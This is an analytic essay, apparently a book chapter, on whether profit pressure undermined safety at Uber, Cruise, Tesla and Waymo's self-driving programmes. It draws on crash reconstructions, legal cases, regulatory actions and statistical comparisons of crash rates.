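### Charges, changes and a sale

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 the prosecutor of Yavapai County, who had taken over the case because of a possible conflict of interest in the county where Herzberg died, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

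Vasquez was responsible for watching the road, and her failure to do so was serious. But she was the only person charged, an hourly employee at the end of a chain of decisions that other people had made. A company that expects only the operator to be prosecuted has less reason to worry about those earlier decisions, although it still has to fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for jaywalkers and no longer waited before emergency braking, and Uber left Volvo's own emergency braking system switched on.

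In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. This evidence is limited because Uber had designed several of the fixes around this crash. The company also reported no increase in false alarms, but its cars were driving at little more than half the earlier top speed. Business Insider later reported that some insiders doubted Uber had solved the unit's internal problems. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and to invest $400 million in that company.

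### Would a careful non-profit have done the same?

A non-profit developer would also have started with incomplete software and had trouble with false alarms. It might well have disabled Volvo's automatic braking for a while to prevent conflicts with its own system. It would also have had a reason besides profit to want more test miles from each employee, since developing a safe car sooner would save lives sooner. Non-profits also have deadlines and demonstrations to meet for their donors.

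A careful company would not have removed so many protections at once. With the factory automatic braking turned off and its own emergency braking restricted, it would have kept the second operator, or at least tested whether one person stayed alert. A company could use two operators and still do business, as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise did (Fortune, 2019).

Profit doesn't easily explain some of Uber's neglect. The Tempe centre employed 254 operators, and reviewing ten minutes of video of each one every week would have taken about 42 hours, roughly one full-time job. A company that cared only about money should have paid for that, given what a death would cost it. Haste and inexperience explain the omission better, though commercial pressure may have caused the haste.

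The cut to one operator is the best evidence of crowding out. Uber itself said that one reason was to run more test cars, and it went ahead despite some safety concerns, according to Fortune (2018). The evidence is weaker for the braking decisions. The pressure to impress Khosrowshahi is well documented, as is the danger of driving without emergency braking, but the claim that this pressure led to the braking decisions rests on press reports of unnamed employees and unpublished documents. Uber's technical reasons for those decisions would have existed without any demonstration ride.

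## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a dragged pedestrian and an incomplete account

Cruise was already selling driverless rides when one of its cars badly injured a pedestrian, whereas Uber was still testing when its car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. General Motors owned about 80% of Cruise, according to Fortune (2024). In August 2023, California cleared Cruise and Waymo to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the evening of 2 October, an empty Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

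The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms and released the report (Cruise, 2024).

### The second movement

A human driver in a Nissan caused the first collision. The woman was crossing against the signal and had paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her in front of the robotaxi in the next lane, and drove away soon afterwards. Exponent reconstructed the timing from the robotaxi's data:

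| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.8 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then moves forward with her underneath | 0, then up to 7.7 |
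| 5.8 | The software detects a wheel fault and orders an immediate stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest | 0 |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been early enough. The robotaxi therefore had about 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her to start braking, which is too short for most human drivers at night but a long time for a computer. Instead, it sped up slightly, because its software did not account for the Nissan hitting her and throwing her sideways.

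The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, Cruise's software estimated which part of the car had made contact, using the last tracked position of whatever it hit. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact. It then ordered the car to pull over into the outermost lane, instead of making the emergency stop it would have ordered after a frontal impact.

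The robotaxi was already in that lane, but it drove on because someone had mislabelled the lane's edge in its map. A camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, apparently obstructed by her body. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, since it could have gone on for up to 100 feet or a full block.

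Pulling over is usually considerate, because a car stopped in traffic can block an ambulance or cause another crash. California also required driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a safe and controlled stop, and Cruise had designed its cars to stop out of traffic if possible. But blocking a lane does far less harm than dragging someone. If the harm of blocking the lane is 1 and the harm of dragging a trapped person is 10,000 (invented weights), the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 0.01%.

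The chance was far higher in this case, because the software had just lost track of a pedestrian and the car had then hit something. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. A robotaxi can stay stopped while a remote employee checks its cameras. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to install new software that it said would have kept the car stopped.

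### What people expect after a crash

Almost three years earlier, Krügel, Uhl and their colleague Bryn Balcombe had asked 1,138 Americans how a self-driving car should behave after a collision. They reused the road-worker scenario from their earlier American experiments. Each worker in the group of five faced a 0.2% risk of death and the single worker faced a 1% risk, so expected deaths were equal.

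The researchers then varied which crash the car could detect. If it detected a crash, it would stop, call the police and record what had happened. Otherwise it would simply drive on. Every crash was fatal either way, so detection could not help the victims. It changed people's answers all the same:

| Which crash the car could detect | Share who would endanger the single worker |
|---|---|
| No information given | 61% |
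| Only a crash with the five workers | 48% |
| Only a crash with the single worker | 72% |

Some participants evidently disliked a hit-and-run so much that they would put different people at risk to avoid one. More than 90% thought self-driving cars should stop, call the police and record the crash, and more than 80% expected them to be able to. Participants rated their willingness to pay for the equipment between 65 and 71 out of 100 on average, but they didn't actually have to pay. The analysis included only the 612 people who had correctly answered a difficult question about the scenario.

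Under Article 31 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, a driver must stop after a crash and help establish who was responsible, but a 2020 proposal would have exempted automated systems from that article. In 2024 Krügel wrote that no regulation yet defined how a self-driving car must behave after a collision. The robotaxi in San Francisco detected the collision and stopped, so a duty to detect collisions would not have been enough; a rule would also have had to require the car to stay where it was until somebody had checked underneath.

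Federal rules were stricter about reporting. The road safety agency, NHTSA, required a written description of what happened before, during and after a crash, with the first report due within a day.

### What Cruise knew and whom it told

The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had a video that proved them wrong, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. One of them wrote that the company was "under siege". At 12:53 a.m. Cruise published a statement that omitted the dragging, because the people drafting it didn't yet know about it. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any executive learned of the dragging that night.

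At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in an online chat with 77 colleagues that the car had moved after the impact, and confirmed that he believed the woman had been underneath. More than 100 employees attended a 6:00 meeting that covered the movement. The senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 and decided to leave the public statement as it was. One employee said they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

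Well into that afternoon, Cruise's press officers told reporters that the car had come "to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. They also showed a video that left out the dragging. Outlets including CNBC and ABC News repeated the false claim. When a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging two days later, Cruise chose not to answer. Its head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

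Cruise planned to play regulators the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, and wait for questions. While preparing for the NHTSA briefing, its deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But the video kept freezing during the briefing, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed. A company lawyer wrote afterwards that the meeting had gone "as well as it could" and that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

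| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them on 3 October | When they received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A shortened video and a false claim that the car had stopped at once | Cruise never showed it to them |
| NHTSA | A video that froze, then a written report without the dragging | That afternoon |
| California's DMV | A video whose length is disputed, with no mention of the dragging | By 13 October |
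| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, with confirmation of the movement when they asked | At the meeting |
| California's Public Utilities Commission | A phone call with no mention of the dragging | 19 October |

The DMV insists that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees interviewed about the meeting said they had played the full version, but one agreed with the DMV, and an examination of the presenter's computer couldn't settle the question. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have told the DMV about the dragging in any case. Other employees recalled hearing that a colleague from the meeting was relieved that the officials hadn't noticed.

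The city officials' video played without interruption, and they noticed the dragging immediately. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it. The DMV eventually learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise relied mainly on a paralegal to write its reports to NHTSA, and he said he had not known about the dragging. His supervisor had attended the NHTSA briefing and was one of the three people he asked to approve the first draft. The revised version replaced "launching" the pedestrian with "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It included the dragging only in the third report, on 3 November, after General Motors urged it to.

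### Bad judgement or intent to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials, so hiding the dragging from the DMV would have made little sense.

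That is a good argument that Cruise had no plan to hide the dragging from every regulator, but it does less to rule out that employees hoped nobody would ask. It doesn't excuse the conduct towards reporters at all, because senior communications staff knew about the movement while their team was still denying it.

The finding is also limited as evidence because Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and its clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors.

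Ten months later, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding. In return, prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. Companies sign such agreements partly to avoid a trial, so the admission isn't a court's verdict. Still, it deserves more weight than the finding on the written report, because it went against Cruise's interest, while the finding favoured the law firm's client.

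Luu, who published a detailed summary of the report, argues that the conduct it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large technology companies. If so, Cruise's managers may have brought the industry's ordinary habits into a business where withholding a fact can put people in danger. Even if such conduct is common, reporters still received a false statement.

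### The pressure to expand

On the morning after the crash, the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the company's San Francisco fleet. An earlier collision with a fire truck had led the DMV to request a 50% cut in that fleet, according to InsideEVs. Cruise was also exploring services in other American cities, Japan and Dubai. General Motors put more than $10 billion into Cruise over eight years, and another setback in San Francisco threatened that investment.

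Cruise's decision to keep driving is at least as revealing as its disclosures. Engineers asked that same day whether the company should ground its cars until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused because they thought the crash was extremely rare and the cars' overall record was good. Cruise called it the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but one injury is too few to estimate a rate. By the usual statistical margin, the true rate could be anywhere from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million.

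The cars therefore stayed on San Francisco's streets for three more weeks with a known fault. The fault mattered only in rare crashes, and taking the cars off the road would have denied passengers rides that may have been safer than the alternatives. But pedestrians bore the added risk, and most of them could not have known about it.

General Motors' defence was that safety came before growth. In its annual report for 2022, the company set the goal of delivering self-driving services "as soon as possible" but called safety "the gating metric", meaning that expansion depended on it. Cruise's executives also had a legitimate reason to correct the early stories, because a human driver had caused the first collision. Vogt reportedly wanted a shorter video partly to spare viewers the woman's injuries. That could justify cutting the footage, but it could not justify telling reporters that the car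 had stopped at once.

### Permits, penalties and the end of the robotaxis

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect and no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). According to the Times of San Diego, the DMV said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere. Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned in November, and the company cut 900 jobs a month later, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

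Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million fine over its incomplete crash reports, and the deferred prosecution added a $500,000 fine. It had also offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000. Together these come to about 0.02% of what General Motors had invested. The woman, whose injuries were life-threatening, reached a multimillion-dollar settlement with General Motors, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe*.

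Even the company's openness about its failings had a commercial purpose. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that General Motors hoped admitting to poor leadership would help get the cars back on the road. Driverless service never resumed, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

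One reading is that profit drove the concealment. The best evidence is that executives knew the facts but kept them from the press to avoid more bad headlines while they were seeking permission to grow. The evidence from Cruise's dealings with regulators is more mixed, because the company did give them the video. Resentment at being blamed for the Nissan's collision also explains some of the executives' behaviour, and people running a non-profit might have felt it too.

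The case could also be read as the market and the regulators working, since a company that hid a fact lost its permits and then its business. But the suspension was also based on the safety of the cars, and General Motors kept the business going for another 14 months before giving it up for reasons that included cost. Waymo kept operating in the same city. The discovery also depended partly on luck, because the DMV might have found out later if the video had frozen in front of the city officials as well.

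The two readings are compatible. Several agencies were about to receive the video, so a company calmly weighing its profits would have disclosed the dragging on the first morning. Cruise's leaders were thinking about that day's headlines instead. Commercial worries can keep executives from being honest even when honesty would be more profitable, and the threat of losing a permit does little to deter executives who aren't thinking that far ahead.

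## Tesla: how a product is named, sold and supervised

Unlike Cruise, which gave a false account of one crash, Tesla is mainly criticised for what it told customers before they got into the car. Its Autopilot system steered within a lane and controlled the speed, and its "Full Self-Driving" system (FSD) also handles junctions and city streets. Both are driver assistance systems, so the owner has to supervise them. Tesla's robotaxis, including the new Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, are self-driving cars.

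Evidence about driver assistance is a poor guide to driverless cars, and vice versa. Nobody in a Cybercab can take over, but a person using driver assistance may catch the software's mistakes, so the crash record of driver assistance depends on the driver as well as the software.

### How a more reliable system can be more dangerous

Suppose a driver assistance system fails $f$ times per mile, and drivers aren't watching for a share $d$ of the time. If attentive drivers catch every failure, then

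$$\text{uncaught failures per mile} = f \times d$$

Suppose a car's software fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver looks away 2% of the time. A failure then goes uncaught every 50,000 miles on average. If the software becomes ten times as reliable, drivers who rarely see it fail might look away 30% of the time, and a failure would go uncaught about every 33,000 miles. These figures are invented, but people do relax around machines that seldom fail, as Uber's operator did in Tempe.

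A name such as "Full Self-Driving" can raise $d$ before the owner has driven a mile.

Manufacturers can keep $d$ down with driver monitoring, which checks whether the driver is paying attention, sounds warnings and eventually locks the driver out of the system. They can also use geofencing, which stops the system from starting on unsuitable roads. But a lockout takes away something the customer paid for, and a system that works only on highways is harder to sell than one that works almost everywhere.

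### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone while trying to book a flight and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

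Tesla told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The software gauged his attention by the force of his hands on the wheel, and some owners fooled it by wedging an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. A driver who ignored the warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

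That is about one strikeout every four days. If each strikeout had disabled Autopilot for a week and McGee's habits had stayed the same, he would have been without it nearly two-thirds of the time, including when he reached the stop sign. But few customers would be happy with a feature that was usually unavailable, so a company has a commercial reason to prefer a milder rule.

Benavides's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it couldn't handle, it did too little to keep them attentive, and its automatic emergency braking responded only to objects in the car's lane. The system had detected the stop sign, the parked SUV and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

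Tesla (2025) told the court that McGee was the only cause of the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and he admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla said that he had not read or followed its warnings, and that tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 found none that could have avoided a crash at his speed. It also objected that the jury had heard about unrelated crashes, Elon Musk's predictions and Tesla's handling of the crash data, even though the judge had found no bad faith over the data.

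Tesla's argument is strong on braking, because a car that overrode the driver's pedal input could also cause crashes. It is weaker on monitoring and geofencing. Tesla stressed that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified any 2019 car with all three missing features, but General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with monitoring and geofencing since 2017. Its Super Cruise system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check where the driver was looking.

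It is harder to show that these features would have prevented the crash. People drop phones in ordinary cars too, and nobody can prove that McGee would have kept his eyes on the road without Autopilot. But a driver who has to steer can't safely look down for long, because at 62 mph a car covers 83 metres in three seconds.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

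In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported the company in July. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that braking for objects outside the lane would have made cars stop for phantom threats, and that ordinary consumers in 2019 would not have expected any of the missing features. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, Electrek reports. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The appeal is still pending, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which shows no new step since July.

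The argument about consumers is awkward for Tesla because marketing affects what people expect. Under one of Florida's legal tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Tesla told viewers of its 2016 promotional video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and it had staged the footage. Tesla answers that Musk's statements were about future cars, but drivers who hear such claims may not distinguish those cars from the ones they own.

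### California's case against the names

From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars couldn't do. California's DMV brought a case against Tesla in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard it in July 2025. In its final decision, announced in California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department found that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. China's 2025 guidelines also prohibit claims that go beyond what a system can do.

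The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and said it would suspend sales only if Tesla did not deal with its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". According to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing by 17 February 2026 and so avoided any suspension.

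The case forced a correction, but it came more than two years after the DMV's accusations, and Tesla didn't lose a day of sales. The new name is more accurate, though "supervised" contradicts "full self-driving". The ruling was about advertising and did not establish that the names had caused any particular crash.

Tesla also dropped Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January. On 14 February, the day of the DMV's deadline, it ended FSD's $8,000 one-time purchase option, leaving only a $99 monthly subscription. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) points out that these changes steered owners towards a paid product.

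Buyers who say Tesla deceived them about self-driving have also brought a class action. In August 2026, Tesla asked an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Tesla argued that there is no proof every buyer saw the disputed statement on its website.

### Cameras without radar or lidar

In 2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras. Waymo and Zoox use cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla's engineering argument is that people drive by sight and roads suit human vision, so good enough software should be able to drive with cameras alone. Musk also argues that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which reading to use when they conflict.

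Critics reply that cameras, radar and lidar fail in different conditions, so one can cover for another. Suppose a camera system misses one hazard in 10,000 and radar misses one in 100. If their failures are independent and the car brakes when either detects something, it misses one hazard in a million. But it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. If the cameras produce one false alarm every 10,000 miles and the radar one every 1,000, the car has eleven times as many false alarms as it would with cameras alone. Tesla therefore has a real argument, and whether extra sensors help depends on how well the software combines them.

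Camera failures also come in clusters, which averages don't show. Fog or low sun can affect several cameras at once, and having more cameras of the same kind then helps little. Radar works better in fog, so software could rely on it more when the cameras perform poorly.

NHTSA is investigating whether FSD fails to recognise that glare, fog or dust has degraded its view and to warn the driver in time. The investigation covers nine crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the agency calls this failure an alleged defect. It requests all materials related to an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. It also asks about a software update that uses the camera sensors' light counts directly, including whether the update would have helped in the crashes.

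The investigation covers supervised cars, so it can't show how well a Cybercab copes with fog. But the choice of sensors matters more in a driverless car, because no human is there to notice glare on the windscreen and slow down.

If sensors cost $500 a car (an invented figure), a company that builds 1.5 million cars a year saves $750 million a year by leaving them out. Tesla also had a reason to defend its 2016 announcement that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving, because admitting that they needed lidar would have reduced the value of software it had already sold.

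### The Cybercab and the missing brake pedal

Under the US system of self-certification, Tesla itself declared that the Cybercab meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. These standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags, but not how well software drives, so a self-driving car could meet them all and still misjudge a cyclist.

Many of the standards assume a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a foot control. A company whose car doesn't comply can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. The agency invites public comments, and in a case like this it has to find that the car is at least as safe overall as one that complies. The law limits such exemptions to 2,500 vehicles a year.

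Zoox first tried to avoid this limit. In 2022 it certified its own robotaxi, which has no manual controls, and NHTSA opened an investigation. An inspection report in December 2024 listed several apparent violations, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). In August 2025 the agency allowed Zoox to use the vehicles for research and demonstrations. It closed the investigation after Zoox agreed to remove all claims of full compliance, as Husch Blackwell's *NHTSA Grants First-Ever US Exemption for Purpose-Built Robotaxi Fleet* (2025) explains.

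Zoox then applied to operate commercially, and NHTSA (2026) granted an exemption from parts of eight standards, valid from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The agency also controls how Zoox operates through authorisations it can widen as the technology matures.

Tesla has taken the position that Zoox abandoned. It began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 1,000 vehicles. The agency wants to know what data Tesla relied on and how far the company treated some standards as inapplicable to the Cybercab.

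| | Zoox's robotaxi | Tesla's Cybercab |
|---|---|---|
| First claim of compliance | 2022, later withdrawn | 2026, maintained so far |
| Basis for commercial rides | Federal exemption | Tesla's own certification |
| Limit on production | 2,500 a year | None |
| Federal safety finding before paid rides | Yes | No |

Musk's strategy depends on building Cybercabs by the millions, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). At the limit of 2,500 a year, the first million would take 400 years. Tesla's chief of vehicle engineering, Lars Moravy, said the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about its plans for years.

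Tesla's approach avoids the safety finding and operating conditions that came with Zoox's exemption, which is a stronger objection than the missing brake pedal. A driverless car without a pedal may endanger nobody, and NHTSA is already rewriting the brake standard that requires one, along with several others. NHTSA says that companies may no longer need individual exemptions once it finishes, but that the existing standards remain in force until then.

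On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information, to be answered under oath. Among other things, it asked how the Cybercab, which has no pedals, complies with the foot-control rule, and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported on 6 November that Tesla had answered but had marked the entire file confidential. The file may contain real trade secrets, but the public can't judge Tesla's argument without seeing it. Tesla aims to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

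NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a separate complaint, in which a petitioner sent three video links as evidence that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. In October the agency began considering whether to investigate.

### Does faster deployment save lives?

Tesla argues that punishing it for Autopilot would discourage safety features and "cost lives both now and in the long run". It publishes crash figures to support its safety claims. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven in Teslas with Autopilot technology in use and one for every 993,000 miles driven without using it. It put the US average at one per 702,000 miles.

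These numbers compare different kinds of driving. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose Autopilot had no effect on crashes, and cars crashed once every 4 million miles on highways and once every 800,000 miles elsewhere. If 95% of Autopilot miles and 25% of other miles were on highways, Tesla would report one crash per 3.3 million miles with Autopilot and one per million without it, so Autopilot would seem to make driving more than three times as safe.

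Goodall corrected some of Tesla's earlier figures in this way. The crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower than with simpler driver assistance, but only 10% lower after he adjusted for highway driving. Comparing Tesla's figures with the national average has further problems. Teslas are newer than the average car, and Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, while the national figure also includes milder crashes. To its credit, Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot even if the system switched off up to five seconds before impact.

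Outsiders also need reliable data to check the company's claims. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA questioned Tesla about numerous crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Another NHTSA inquiry, described in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), concerns alleged traffic violations by cars using FSD.

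None of this proves that Autopilot is dangerous, and it may well prevent crashes when drivers stay attentive. But even a large benefit wouldn't justify weak monitoring. The plaintiffs in Benavides wanted Autopilot with stricter limits, so to defend the weaker ones Tesla would have to show that stricter limits would cause more deaths than they prevent, perhaps because annoyed owners would stop using the system. Tesla's figures for supervised cars are also no evidence that a Cybercab is safe. Tesla would need crash rates from cars with nobody at the wheel, which Waymo already publishes for its own cars.

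### Where the record shows a commercial motive

Tesla's advertising provides the clearest evidence of the pull of profit. It was meant to sell cars and software, and it promised trips without any action by the driver, while Tesla's own instructions required constant attention. So the company had the correct information but told potential buyers something more attractive. There is no public evidence, though, that anyone chose the product names knowing that drivers would trust the system too much.

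Certifying the Cybercab without an exemption helps Tesla commercially because it avoids the production limit. Tesla may also sincerely believe that the rules allow this, and nobody has yet shown that the decision made the car less safe.

Weak monitoring and the lack of geofencing are consistent with a commercial motive, but the trial evidence described here doesn't show that Tesla chose them to protect sales. The punitive damages don't show this either. By Tesla's account, Florida law requires a reckless disregard for human life for such damages, and a company can show that disregard through carelessness as well as greed.

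The removal of radar also fits a commercial motive, and the documents that NHTSA has requested could provide better evidence of why Tesla removed it. If one of them, "Radar Saves Us", shows that engineers warned that cameras alone were less safe and managers removed radar anyway to save money, that would be crowding out. If it describes a problem that Tesla solved before removing the radar, it would support the company's engineering case.

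## Waymo: safety record, assertive driving and rapid growth

Waymo's published crash figures, unlike Tesla's, cover only miles driven without a human driver. Waymo counted 271.3 million such miles by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That record helps the company win permits and passengers, so Waymo is the best available example of a business where safety also helps profit.

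### What the crash rates show

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. The company counts every crash, whoever caused it and whoever got hurt. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
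| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The rows for pedestrians and cyclists matter most for fair exposure to risk, because they show that these cars also made the streets safer for people who weren't riding in them.

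The human rates come from police records and mileage data for the same counties, without freeways. Crash rates vary a lot within a county, so Waymo weights each small area by how much its own cars drive there:

$$b = \sum_c s_c \, b_c$$

Here $b_c$ is the human crash rate in area $c$ and $s_c$ is that area's share of Waymo's miles. Suppose humans have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the fair human benchmark is 5.2 crashes per million miles, even if the county average is much lower.

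Waymo also corrects for crashes that aren't reported to police. NHTSA estimates that these include 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported number of injury crashes by 0.68. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

### How far to trust the comparison

San Francisco has a large influence on the result. It accounts for 30% of the miles but, on Waymo's figures, almost 60% of the injury crashes avoided, because human drivers' crash rate there is so high. Even if the true human rate in San Francisco were only half of what Waymo assumes, the overall reduction would still be about 76%, so only a very large error would overturn the main finding.

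The figure for serious injuries is less certain. The 95% reduction is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. By the usual statistical margin, the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%. Waymo uses police reports to classify the severity of these crashes, and records it as unknown when it can't get a report in time. Three additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

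There isn't enough data yet to tell whether the cars prevent deaths. Suppose human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round number invented for illustration. They would have about 2.7 over 271 million miles, and a fleet that was no safer would still have a 7% chance of none. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries for now and plans to report them separately later. It also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a company's simulation of its own software is much weaker evidence than real driving.

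Waymo's comparison is also limited because it uses average drivers rather than the careful and competent drivers in Britain's proposed safety standard. If careful drivers have a third fewer injury crashes than average, as in the earlier invented example, Waymo's cars would have about 73% fewer than careful drivers. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, which affects crash rates.

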